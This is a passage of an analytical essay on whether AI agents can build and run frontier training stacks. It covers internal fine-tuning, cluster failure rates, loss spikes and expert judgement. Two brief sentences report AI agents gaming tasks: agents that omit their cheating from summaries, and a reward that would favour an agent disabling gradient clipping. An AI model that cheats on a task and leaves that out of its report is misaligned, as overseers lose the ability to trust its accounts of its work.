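Comparing gradients can't reveal problems that appear only at full size. To find those, the lab has to run the new software on the whole cluster. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, one hour on the cluster that trained Llama 3 costs about $33,000. Five such tests would cost as much as all of Claude's work on Bun before the merge. A company that spends far more on a single training run can afford that, but the cost rules out the method that worked for Bun, in which agents kept rerunning the tests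 until everything passed.

The lab could instead introduce the new software gradually, first on small research jobs and then on larger ones. Engineers do this with their own changes too. It works, but it takes months instead of days. Most of that time is spent waiting for jobs to run, and faster agents can't shorten that wait much.

Keeping the documents accurate is another problem. Meta updates its context files every few weeks because it considers an outdated file worse than none. Training software can change while a job is running, so a context file from the beginning of the month could describe a parallelism scheme engineers have since replaced. The obvious remedy is to require every code change to include a documentation change, as Lopopolo's team tries to do.

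### Does agent-written code create new gaps?

Agents write down much more than people do. A lab can keep every plan, command and review comment they produce, whereas engineers often explain their reasons only in conversation. In principle, a training stack written by agents could depend on less undocumented expertise than any that people have built.

The quantity of text makes this less useful than it sounds. Claude produced 690 million tokens of output while porting Bun, or roughly 500 million words, which is more than anyone will ever read. Another agent could search the output, but it would need to know what to look for. It also couldn't rely on everything it read, since agents such as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes omit their cheating from their summaries.

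Mistakes can also become conventions. Lopopolo reports that agents copy whatever patterns they find in a repository, including bad ones. His team spent every Friday cleaning up the results until it wrote its preferences down as rules and had agents do the cleanup. In a training stack, an agent might copy another agent's unnecessary workaround into a dozen places. Later agents would then find a pattern that looks deliberate but has no reason behind it.

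People's knowledge of the code may change more than the code itself. Sumner says that anyone who understood Bun in Zig will understand it in Rust, because he insisted on a close translation and read much of it himself. His team had spent years with the original. At OpenAI, Lopopolo's engineers may review the agents' changes but don't have to, and they leave nearly all reviewing to other agents. Most of today's experts learned which faults to suspect first by tracking down faults in training stacks, and engineers would spend much less time doing that if their lab developed its stack the way Lopopolo's team works.

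## Does training on a lab's own code and logs remove the barrier quickly?

A context file helps only if an agent finds it, reads it and acts on it. Internal fine-tuning instead changes the model's parameters by training it on the lab's own code, reviews, logs and records of work. This takes little compute by a lab's standards. Most of the delay comes from preparing good data, checking that the model hasn't become worse at other things, and repeating the process when the code or the model changes.

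### Continued pretraining on code and documents

Continued pretraining applies the model's original training method to the lab's internal repositories and documents. This teaches the model which libraries exist, what inputs their functions take and how engineers usually set up a job. It should also make the model less likely to wrongly default to common practice, as Karpathy's agents did, because it has now seen the lab's own practices many times too.

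The data is easy to find because the lab already owns it, but little of it may be training code. At ten tokens per line, a training stack of a million lines is only 10 million tokens, so a dataset of 10 billion tokens would consist mostly of other code, chats, documents and logs. Finished files also omit the versions the engineers rejected.

The most detailed public account is Google's *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026). It describes Gemini for Google, a version of Gemini that Google trained on about a trillion tokens of internal data. Google's main repository has billions of lines of code and relies heavily on in-house libraries.

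### Supervised training on changes, reviews and work sessions

Supervised training gives the model a situation and the response a person chose, then makes that response more likely. In one of Google's datasets, drawn from code reviews, each example contains the original code, a reviewer's comment and the code after the author addressed the comment. Google counts prediction errors only on the tokens that changed, so the model learns to make the edit instead of repeating the rest of the file.

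Work sessions provide another kind of example. Google's code editor records a series of snapshots while an engineer works. If the program fails to build at snapshot 2 but builds at snapshot 5, the difference between them is probably the repair. Google got millions of examples this way without labelling them by hand. It also used changes that made software faster, traces of how requests moved through its systems, and timelines of what engineers searched for and read.

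Google mixed most of these examples into the continued pretraining and kept a smaller, hand-checked set for a separate supervised stage. That set includes suggestions that engineers had accepted, rejected or rewritten.

A lab could make similar examples from its training jobs by pairing an alert with the commands an engineer ran and the change that got the job running again. Judging by ByteDance's incident records, the lab would have many examples of common faults but very few from frontier-scale jobs.

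How the lab splits its data into training examples matters too. In *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*, Finkler, Janssen and colleagues (2026) worked with two private company repositories at IBM. They built their training pairs around meaningful units of code to help the model learn patterns specific to each repository.

### Reinforcement learning on internal tasks

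In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. The model can learn a sequence of steps that no engineer recorded, such as taking a particular measurement before changing a setting. But each task needs a realistic starting point, a safe copy of the internal tools and a reliable automatic score. Old code changes with tests are a good source of tasks, and so are solved bugs like those in OpenAI's debugging evaluation.

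*Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) gives a reason to go to this trouble. Agents that refine each kernel by trial and error can do well, but the model doesn't improve, so they have to repeat the trial and error for every new task.

The score has to measure what the lab cares about. *NKI-Agent* (2026) gave a small open model supervised training on writing kernels for Amazon's AI chips, then tried reinforcement learning that rewarded any kernel that compiled. The reinforcement learning brought no improvement. A kernel can compile and still give wrong answers, so this reward couldn't teach the model to tell correct kernels from incorrect ones. A score based on a brief drop in the loss would have the same flaw on a training stack, because it would reward the agent that disabled gradient clipping in the invented lab.

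### The cost of one pass

Suppose a lab has collected 10 billion tokens and wants to train a model with 200 billion active parameters (those the model applies to each token). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the gradients. The total is

6 × 200 billion × 10 billion = 1.2 × 10²² operations.

If a GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, close to the rate Meta's GPUs reached when training Llama 3, this takes 30 million GPU-seconds, or about 8,300 GPU-hours. A thousand GPUs would finish in a little over eight hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, the run would cost about $17,000.

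Training the same hypothetical model on a trillion tokens, the size of Google's dataset, would take a hundred times as much compute. That is about 830,000 GPU-hours, or two days on a cluster the size of Llama 3's. It would cost about $1.7 million, which a frontier lab can afford several times a year.

Reinforcement learning can take much more compute than one pass over the text. If a lab had 2,000 internal tasks, made 16 attempts at each, and used eight GPUs for half an hour to test each attempt, the tests alone would take 128,000 GPU-hours, about 15 times as much as the pass over 10 billion tokens. A lab could run them in under a week on 1,000 GPUs. But if each attempt needed Llama 3's whole cluster for an hour, the same number of attempts would occupy that cluster for more than three and a half years. Labs can therefore let agents practise on kernels and small jobs, but hardly at all on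 full-size ones.

The other requirements are mainly people's time and waiting for results. To decide how much of each kind of data to use, Google trained smaller models on different mixtures and compared the results before training the large one. Throughout training, it also tested the model on tasks that included repairing builds, migrating code and answering engineers' questions. Kini and colleagues don't report how long the whole project took.

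### What Google gained

In September 2025, Google compared Gemini for Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public model it was based on. About 29,000 developers took part in a blind, randomised test over seven working days. Most of the use came from agents that could plan a change, edit several files and correct themselves after running tests.

Developers with the internal model needed 23% fewer conversation turns to get what they wanted, and each turn was 9% faster. They accepted 4.5% more of its code blocks and submitted 11–14% more changes that used the agent. The share of accepted code that survived into the final version was 17% higher. Google reports only relative changes. For example, if 60% of the ordinary model's accepted code had survived, about 70% of the internal model's would have.

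These gains are useful, but much smaller than one would expect if the public model had been unable to handle Google's software. Developers said the public model needed significantly more turns to get internal build rules and imports right. Both are local conventions, many of which would fit in a context file.

In offline tests, the internal model scored 5% higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro both on a set of Google's own engineering tasks and on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of problems from public repositories. If training had mainly supplied missing facts about Google's code, the gain on Google's tasks should have been much larger than the gain on SWE-bench Verified. The model may have learned as much from Google's records about editing code in general as about Google.

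Kini and colleagues chose not to compare internal fine-tuning with giving the ordinary model better documents to search, so we can't tell how much of the gain Google could have had without fine-tuning. They also list several successes in daily use, including a migration to larger ID numbers in the advertising software that took an estimated half the usual time. But the comparison there is with doing the work by hand, so it doesn't show what the internal training added.

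None of this evidence compares a model's performance on a training stack before and after internal fine-tuning. Google's paper has no separate results for training infrastructure, and OpenAI's system cards don't include a score on internal bugs for a version of Astra with no training on internal data. A good test would train one of two copies of a model on the lab's records up to a certain date. Both copies would then try to diagnose faults from after that date, using the same tools and documents.

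### Models that stay inside the company

Google seems to think the gains are worth pursuing. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google was relying more heavily on models trained on its internal code, according to a summary in The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*. Google had also formed a special team to improve its coding models, because researchers there thought Anthropic's tools were better.

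Google can't release the internally trained models because they contain trade secrets, according to heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models*. They can still help with public models indirectly, for instance by helping engineers build those models faster. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that internal AI tools were "turbocharging our model and AI tooling development".

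Later reports don't show whether internal training has helped. In September, engineers using Jetski, Google's internal coding tool, preferred the new Gemini 3.8 Flash to Anthropic's Opus, according to some of the employees quoted in Mint's *New Google AI model said to narrow gap on coding ability*, but the report doesn't link this to training on internal code. In October, some employees said that Gemini 4 struggled with certain real coding tasks despite good benchmark scores. Google disputed this, according to Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*, and an employee involved in the model's development said most people there considered it as good as any other.

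A comparison of Google and Anthropic gives some support to the view that a model's general skill matters more than whether it trained on a company's own code. Google had one of the world's largest collections of engineering records, so it should have had a big advantage on its own software by 2026 if familiarity with private code were the main obstacle. McNamee reports in *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* that coding agents wrote around half of Google's code in February, while the head of Anthropic's Claude Code put the figure at his company at "pretty much 100%". The companies may count differently, and Anthropic may train on its own code too.

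### Earlier in-house models

Companies were training models on their own code well before agents became useful. In 2022 Google reported that a small code-completion model cut the time between builds and tests by 6% in a trial with more than 10,000 developers. The following year it described DIDACT, a method for training models on the steps of software development as well as the finished code. One application suggested edits in response to reviewers' comments, and engineers used them to resolve 7.5% of all comments.

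Google later trained larger models partly on DIDACT's data. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* describes using many years of logs of engineers' activity to improve coding tools. In early 2024 Business Insider reported that Google had trained Goose, an internal model descended from Gemini, on 25 years of the company's engineering work. Google didn't publish a comparison of Goose with an ordinary Gemini model.

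Meta measured the effect of internal data more directly with CodeCompose, its code-completion tool. It removed single lines from its own code and had models fill them in. After training on internal code, the models reproduced the exact missing line 40–58% of the time, 1.4 to 4.1 times as often as a model trained only on public code. By then, 16,000 developers had used the tool, and it wrote about 8% of their code.

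CodeCompose improved more than Gemini for Google did, partly because the tests were so different. A small completion model predicts the next line from a short stretch of text, so training on similar lines helps it a lot. Memorised code has probably become less useful as agents have got better at looking things up, for example by opening the file where a function is defined.

### Kernels for Huawei's chips

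Huawei's Ascend chips are a harder test, because far less public code exists for them than for Nvidia's GPUs. Engineers write Ascend kernels in a special language called AscendC and have to manage memory and timing in detail. If the code fails to make one step wait for another when it should, the kernel may stall or produce wrong results without warning.

General models did badly on kernel tasks at first. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) set 285 tasks on each of three platforms: Nvidia's CUDA, Huawei's AscendC and Google's Pallas. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model, passed 164 of the 855 tasks. Its highest pass rate on any one platform was 47%, or about 134 tasks, presumably with CUDA. That leaves about 30 passes on the other two platforms combined.

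Cao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *AscendKernelGen*, tried to fix this with training. They turned documentation and real kernels into examples that explain the reasoning behind the code, used these for supervised training, and then added reinforcement learning based on running the kernels. With ten attempts per task, the model produced code that compiled for 95.5% of the complex kernels and worked correctly for 64.3%, while the team's baseline solved none.

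In their first comparison, the models without the special training had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The specially trained model is based on one with 32 billion, according to Featherless' *KernelGen LM 32B RL*, so some of the difference from those small models could be due to size. A typical mistake by the small models was to call a ready-made function for softmax (a common operation in neural networks) that AscendC doesn't have.

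Wen, Ge and colleagues (2026) simplified the task in *AscendCraft* by having a model write each kernel in a small, simple language that hides many of the chip's awkward details. Experts provided sample programs for each type of operation. The model then translated its program into AscendC in several controlled steps. This produced correct kernels in 90.4% of cases, compared with under 5% when models wrote AscendC directly.

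| Approach | What the model was given | Correct kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Small general models (Cao and colleagues) | The task | 0% of complex kernels |
| Specially trained model (Cao and colleagues) | Training on worked examples, then practice with feedback | 64.3% of complex kernels, within ten attempts |
| Guided translation (Wen and colleagues) | Expert examples and a simpler language | 90.4%, across seven types of operation |

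The two methods used different sets of kernels, so the table doesn't show which is better. Huawei's *CANN Bench* (2026) criticizes existing Ascend tests for either covering the chip as one platform among many or being tied to a particular team's training method. But both studies show that the gap was largely a lack of knowledge that people could supply in a usable form. Wen and colleagues supplied it through expert examples and careful language design, much as Meta supplied documentation for its own chip.

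A small model with specialized training can also compete with a larger general one. In *NKI-Agent*, the open model with supervised training solved 15 of 60 tasks (25%) on Amazon's chips, at a hundredth of the cost of Claude Sonnet 4, which solved 9 (15%). Chance could explain the difference in tasks solved, but not the difference in cost. Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and newer models are much better at writing kernels.

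### Do records contain what experts can't explain?

The case for internal fine-tuning would be much stronger if models could learn experts' unstated practice just from records of their work, and a study of customer support suggests that they sometimes can. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed about 5,000 support workers at a large software company as the company gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant read customers' chats and suggested replies, which workers could ignore.

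Workers with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled workers resolved 34% more, while the best improved by almost nothing. With the assistant, people with two months' experience did as well as people with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the assistant learned the best workers' habits and passed them on to others. They found that weaker workers' messages became more like those of stronger workers. Workers also kept some of their improvement during outages, when the assistant made no suggestions, so they had apparently learned from it. The best workers may not have been able to explain what they did well, but their chats contained examples of it.

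The researchers themselves say the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. A general language model already writes fluent, polite messages, which would help beginners most even if the model had learned nothing from the company's experts. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, found that AI improved workers' interactions with customers but not how well they resolved customers' problems. The AI also disrupted the work of top performers.

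In the version published in 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the average gain at 15% and found small declines in quality among the most skilled workers. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which workers seldom saw but the assistant still had enough training data to handle. By that logic, internal fine-tuning should help most with faults that one engineer sees once a year but the whole lab sees every week.

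Customer support also suits this method unusually well, because most of the work is done in writing. The chat contains the customer's problem, the worker's answer and often the result. A log from a training job might show that an engineer rolled back to yesterday's checkpoint and skipped a batch of text. It wouldn't show that she had considered whether a chip was faulty and decided it wasn't, or that she would have waited if the deadline had been later. A model trained on the log could learn to skip the batch whenever the loss jumps, even when a faulty chip caused the jump.

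Google tried to fill in such gaps for some old code changes by reconstructing a sequence of searches, files and thoughts that could have led an engineer to the final version. Training on these invented records harmed the model's ability to call tools in a later stage of training. Kini and colleagues blame a clash between the format of the reasoning and the exact syntax that tools need. But even well-formatted reasons would still be guesses, and a model trained on them could learn false explanations.

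A lab can do better with new work by asking people to record their reasons when they make a decision. An agent could prompt them with a short question after every restart. This would add some undocumented expertise to the lab's private records, but collecting enough answers would take months, and tired engineers may give poor ones late at night.

### Forgetting, leaks and stale code

Training on a narrow kind of text can damage what a model already knows, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In its first attempt, Google continued training a fully pretrained Gemini on internal data. The model did well on internal work but became much worse at general programming.

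| Model | Data science | Code from descriptions | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 45.8% | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| After continued pretraining | 11.9% | 36.3% | 1.3% |
| With Google's remedies | 39.0% | 70.3% | 12.0% |

To reduce the loss, Google started from an earlier checkpoint, before the base model's training had finished, and mixed in some of the original training data. This recovered most of it, but not all. In the later comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the internal model scored 16% lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, though it did slightly better on some other reasoning tests. A lab might accept that drop in an agent that fixes builds, but it would be more worrying in one that has to diagnose unfamiliar problems.

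A frontier lab can easily start from an earlier checkpoint of its own model, but ordinary firms usually can't, because companies rarely publish such checkpoints. Starting from a checkpoint also ties the internal version to one base model, so the lab has to repeat much of the work for the next one. By the time Kini and colleagues published their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had already released Gemini 3.

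Fine-tuning on internal data can itself require training expertise. When Google fine-tuned Gemini, a mixture-of-experts model, its internal data was so uniform that the model kept sending tokens to the same experts, which received too many and had to drop some. Progress stalled about 45% of the way through the run. The engineers investigated and changed how the model distributed tokens, but the paper doesn't explain the change in enough detail for someone else to copy it. At least for now, running this training requires some of the same people whose knowledge the lab wants to put into the model.

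Code also changes after the training data ends. Suppose an agent learned in March that a function's batch-size argument means the size of each GPU's batch, and in April an engineer changed it to mean the size of the whole batch. The agent may keep using the old meaning even when the new code is in its context. Internal training would then have replaced a habit learned from public code with one that is also outdated. The lab can reduce this risk by training the model on stable conventions and letting it look up frequently changing details in context files, which also cost less than training.

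Training on internal code and logs also risks exposing a lab's secrets. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that they could recover hundreds of exact passages from the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by prompting it. Some of the passages had appeared in only one document. A lab can limit who reads a file, but it can't easily limit who learns a particular fact from a model that the whole company uses. It must either restrict who can use the model or leave out of training the most sensitive material, which may include the details of its largest runs. A competitor that obtained stolen weights would also gain some of the lab's know-how.

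### Can an agent learn on the job?

All these methods update a model in batches, whereas an engineer can learn from a failure on the day it happens. Dwarkesh Patel thinks this difference is fundamental. In a June 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, he argued that employees are valuable largely because they build up context, study their failures and make small improvements as they work. A language model mostly starts each task with the abilities it had on the first day. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending a student away as soon as she makes a mistake and giving the next student written advice.

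Patel accepts that a lab can train a model on a particular skill with reinforcement learning. But he argues that someone has to build the tasks and scores for each skill, and that a job involves too many small, local skills for this to be practical. Working on a training stack requires many such skills, including knowing which team's alerts are reliable.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the model didn't keep learning after its release and that the ability to do so seemed to him part of general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also said that today's systems lack continual learning.

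Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that continual learning matters so much. In interviews in 2025 and a conversation with Patel in February 2026, he argued that broad training combined with a very long context could be enough for most economically valuable work. His best example is programming, where an agent can read a codebase in minutes and gain much of the familiarity that an engineer builds up over months. He also expected labs to make progress on continual learning.

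The evidence from OpenAI and Meta mostly supports Amodei when the knowledge is in the code, since agents in those cases have apparently managed without learning continuously. Patel's argument applies better to knowledge gained by operating a system, which an agent can't get by reading the code, and to skills that written advice conveys poorly. Sonnet 4.6's results on Brainfuck are a small example of such a skill, since advice alone didn't help it at all.

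A single round of internal fine-tuning updates every copy of a model at once, whereas each new engineer may need months to learn a training stack. Even monthly updates would spread lessons through a lab faster than most companies spread them among employees. Between updates, agents could rely on written notes about recent incidents.

Training on a lab's own code and logs works best for lessons for which the lab can provide many examples. A model usually needs a number of examples before training reliably changes its behaviour, and a lab can produce thousands for a common build error. But a particular failure on its largest cluster may happen only once, leaving the lab with a single log, a few messages and whatever the engineers on duty remember.

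## Can agents learn the judgement needed to manage the largest runs?

Hardware breaks several times a day at frontier scale, so agents will get plenty of practice dealing with failures. They will get much less practice with the most expensive decisions, such as whether to abandon a run after several weeks.

### Faults that happen every day

Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 model. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or to change settings. The other 419 were unplanned, about one every three hours, and about 78% of these had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. Software handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times.

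Those figures date from 2024. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives the causes of 678 unexpected interruptions to a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices attached to the server's internal connections | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in the communication library | 61 | 9.0% |
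| Faulty GPU calculation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Everything else | 205 | 30.2% |

This job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, about 40% fewer than the 3.8 implied by Llama 3's figures. Faulty GPU calculation had been the most common cause, but it dropped to fourth after Meta tackled specific failures and aggressively removed malfunctioning GPUs. A bug in the built-in software of some storage drives caused a growing number of failures. An agent trained only on the earlier job's records would have suspected the wrong parts first, but it would soon have had hundreds of new examples from the new cluster to learn from.

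Some of these faults no longer require expertise. When a job hangs, a program at Meta works out which GPUs are waiting for which others and follows the chain back to the machine responsible. This takes less than five seconds, even with 32,000 GPUs.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports much larger counts for ByteDance, with 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones (those with no clear error signal) over three months. It attributes them to work on 9,600 GPUs. That would mean a failure every three minutes, which is hard to believe of a system that spent 97% of its time training, so the counts probably cover many more jobs. Either way, ByteDance has tens of thousands of examples of failures.

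Even frequent faults can call for judgement when a cluster grows. With 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting takes up to 10 minutes, so only 44% of the time goes on training. They redesigned the system so that one copy of the model can fail and recover while the others keep training, which raised the share to 80%. An agent trained on records from the 32,000-GPU job would have seen the restart procedure work well, because it took up only 3–5% of GPU time there.

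### Errors that depend on scale

The 37 numerical errors and corruption cases took much more work than the rest. They came from only seven machines, but tracing them took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Even these errors are becoming fairly common. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta blamed silent corruption for six of Llama 3's interruptions, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

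Experience doesn't always help with such errors. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a ByteDance run on about a thousand GPUs in which an alarm went off after 3,000 steps because the gradients looked wrong. Expert developers spent five days repeating the run with different settings but didn't find the cause. It was a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on which of two operations finishes first. The bug corrupted a few numbers on one GPU, and only when the text contained a rare pattern of tokens.

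OpGuard, the tool ByteDance now uses, compares a suspect run with a trusted one. It records a compact fingerprint of the numbers at matching points in both and finds the first point where they differ, even by a single bit. Zhou and colleagues report that it has helped diagnose 20 bugs in production jobs and cut diagnosis time from days to minutes. An agent could run the same comparison without the experts' intuition. But the tool needs a trusted version of the same calculation, and it can't assess whether the calculation was a good idea.

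Some mistakes are harmless until a job reaches a certain size. In May 2026, Dwarkesh Patel published *Notes on pretraining parallelisms*, partly based on a conversation with an unnamed person about why large runs fail. According to one story in the notes, OpenAI had trouble with its original GPT-4 run because it added numbers from different GPUs in a 16-bit format. Above 2,048, this format can represent only even numbers, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives a result that is rounded back down to 2,048.

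Suppose each GPU contributes a 1, and the computer adds them one at a time. With 1,000 GPUs the total is correct, so a test at that scale would have passed. With 10,000 the total stops growing at 2,048, about a fifth of the right answer. (The limit in Patel's notes is 1,024, but the format can represent every whole number up to 2,048.)

The story and the notes' rumours about failures at Meta and Google are second-hand. Patel's contact expected new problems to keep appearing at each new scale. Wan and colleagues provide firmer evidence that new features bring new failures. They report several code failures at ByteDance after engineers first used a long-context feature in a large job.

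### When the loss jumps

A sudden jump in the loss, called a spike, sometimes disappears by itself and sometimes ruins a run. When the loss rises and stays high, the run has diverged.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates one possible cause with a model with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its loss is (*ab* − 1)²/2, so every pair whose product is 1 is a perfect solution. These solutions form a valley whose sides get steeper as *a*² + *b*² increases. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and training becomes unstable when the learning rate times *a*² + *b*² exceeds 2.

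If both parameters are 1, *a*² + *b*² is 2, and a learning rate of 0.5 is safe. If they are 4 and ¼, the sum is about 16, and the same learning rate makes each update overshoot the valley floor by more than the one before. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* also describes how researchers reproduced two other kinds of instability in small models. Nobody yet knows which mechanism causes the spikes in large runs.

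Engineers can remedy loss spikes without fully explaining them. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google saw roughly 20 spikes while training PaLM. Each time, Google returned to a checkpoint from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the batch that had triggered the spike. More recent teams distinguish narrow spikes, which recover without help, from wide ones. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open model, reports letting narrow spikes pass and rolling back only for wide ones.

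Rolling back is fairly cheap. In Meta's 100,000-GPU system, a normal step takes about 20 seconds, so repeating 100 steps takes 33 minutes. Restarting takes another 10. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, 98,000 GPUs cost $196,000 an hour, so the rollback costs about $140,000. If ignoring a harmful spike would waste a day of training, worth $4.7 million, the lab should roll back whenever the chance of harm is above 3%, a rule that a simple program could follow.

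Slow deterioration is a harder problem. Suppose the engineers notice after three weeks that the model is slightly worse than expected. Starting again would throw away about $99 million of computing. They have to judge whether there is a bug, how much it will matter by the end of the run, and whether they can repair the damage without going back. SmolLM3's team restarted after a trillion tokens, but that run used only 384 GPUs.

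Better training recipes can make such decisions rarer. Meta saw few loss spikes while training Llama 3 and never had to intervene because of divergence. But this also means that one of the best-documented large runs contains no example of how to rescue a diverging model.

### Two examples in ten runs

Suppose a particular kind of failure happens in one in five large runs. A lab that did ten runs would see it about twice on average, with an 11% chance of never seeing it. Even if the lab saw it twice, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

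Learning what to do about the failure is harder still. If one remedy works 80% of the time and another 50%, the lab would need to try each about 39 times to tell them apart reliably by the usual statistical standards. That requires 78 failures, or 390 runs at one failure in every five. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* describes pretraining, the main stage of training, as a few big runs a year. At three a year, 390 runs would take 130 years.

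Luck makes each example less informative. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), two of four small runs diverged, though the four differed only in their random seed. The researchers therefore repeated each experiment with 20 seeds. A lab makes only one attempt at its largest run, so it can't tell from a good result whether its decisions were good.

However, people face the same shortage of examples, since no engineer has managed 390 frontier-scale runs. If experienced engineers make good decisions, they must be relying on something else, such as an understanding of how training works, years of smaller runs or what colleagues have told them. An agent could learn from all of these. The engineers' judgement may also be poor, in which case an agent has less to match.

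OpenAI says that Astra's good result on NanoGPT, the company's single-GPU training test, does not demonstrate the ability to "design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs". Derisking a run means finding out in advance, usually with smaller experiments, what could go wrong. An agent working on one GPU never has to divide a model among machines or decide whether to stop thousands of them, and it can recover from most mistakes by trying again. But the test's limits aren't evidence that Astra would fail at the larger job.

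### What happened during GPT-4.5's training

In April 2025, OpenAI released Sam Altman's interview with three people who had worked on GPT-4.5: Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of its pretraining; Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect; and Daniel Selsam, a researcher. It is one of the few first-hand accounts of managing a frontier-scale run.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team started planning about a year before the run and carried out several large derisking runs. It still started the final run with some problems unsolved, because solving them all first would have taken too long. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-generated summary with quotations, includes a remark that the model took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

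Once the run was under way, the team spent a lot of time watching loss curves. One member compared interpreting the noisy signals to "reading tea leaves". *GPT-4.5* quotes a team member who, when asked how often something looked really bad but turned out to be fine, answered "probably about half the time". The speaker thought this was about right, because fewer false alarms would have meant the team wasn't looking closely enough.

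One problem was a crash that happened only once every hundred or thousand steps. It would have been easy to ignore, but the team kept looking for the cause. They also had several other open problems with different symptoms, and they voted on which suspected bug was responsible. The correct answer was the one with the fewest votes, a bug in PyTorch's summation function on a code path that few other users reached. Fixing it resolved several apparently unrelated problems. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* says that the bug had also caused silent errors.

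Expert intuition doesn't look very valuable in this story. The team's collective guess was wrong, and someone found the bug by reading the code, which agents already do well. The bug was also in PyTorch, which is public. But somebody had to decide that a rare crash deserved so much attention in the middle of an enormous project. An agent that had learned from thousands of harmless warnings might have dismissed it.

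Paino also said that OpenAI could now retrain GPT-4 with perhaps five to ten people. As evidence he cited GPT-4o, a model about as good as GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained with far fewer people, using much of the work behind GPT-4.5. Okemwa's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* also quotes Selsam, who called knowing that something is possible "a huge cheat code".

This suggests that much of the expertise behind a large run ends up in the software. An agent would then inherit it, as Sol inherited the existing configuration when it trained Luna. The expertise that remains with people is mostly about the next increase in scale. Tootoonchian said that GPT-4.5 was at the edge of what the old system could handle, and that another tenfold increase would require better fault tolerance. Failures also became rarer during the run as the team got to know the new hardware.

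Interconnects, drawing partly on private conversations with leaders at frontier labs, advises teams to expect some training runs to fail and not to overreact. It adds that the best employees inevitably hold a lot of know-how. One skill it mentions is managing "yolo runs", in which a team gambles on many changes at once without testing each separately. The records of such a run may therefore not show which changes worked.

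### Bombs and lasers

Two older studies suggest that expertise like this can be very hard to pass on in writing. In a 1995 paper, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied how nuclear weapons are designed, mainly by interviewing people at American weapons laboratories. Designers relied heavily on computer simulations, but the simulations left things out. They had learned how far to trust the simulations by comparing their predictions with real explosions.

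The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so new designers could no longer learn from tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if the experienced designers retired without successors, the world might partly "uninvent" the bomb. Documents would survive, but a later generation would have to rediscover much of the judgement needed to use them.

Harry Collins found something similar in the early 1970s, when British laboratories were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. No group he studied succeeded using written information alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had a working laser, though some groups with such contact still failed. The instructions left out some important details, such as keeping certain wires short, because the builders didn't yet know that these details mattered.

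The nuclear case is the closer parallel to training runs. Engineers who plan a frontier-scale run also have to judge how far to trust small experiments, and they learn this by comparing predictions with full-size results. Salpekar and colleagues, for example, tested on 256 GPUs whether their recovery method harmed the model, then extrapolated to a system about 400 times as large.

The laser comparison is weaker because the groups Collins studied had to build their lasers by hand. A lab can copy software exactly, including details that nobody has recognised as important. If short wires had been a setting in a configuration file, every laboratory would have had them from the start.

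Training also leaves much better evidence than a nuclear test. A lab can save the model's state, repeat part of the run and compare every number, as ByteDance does. Labs still carry out large runs, and the experts who manage them work alongside the agents that might replace them. MacKenzie and Spinardi were concerned about a generation of weapons designers who could no longer consult experienced colleagues or run their own tests.

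### How a lab could create more examples

Small experiments can supply some of the missing experience. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) provoked spikes in small models by choosing suitable learning rates, and found that a few tokens with extremely high losses accounted for most of each sudden spike. Skipping those tokens removed the spikes but made the model learn less well overall, and the paper found no practical rule for a real run. An agent could repeat such experiments thousands of times without learning whether spikes at frontier scale have the same causes.

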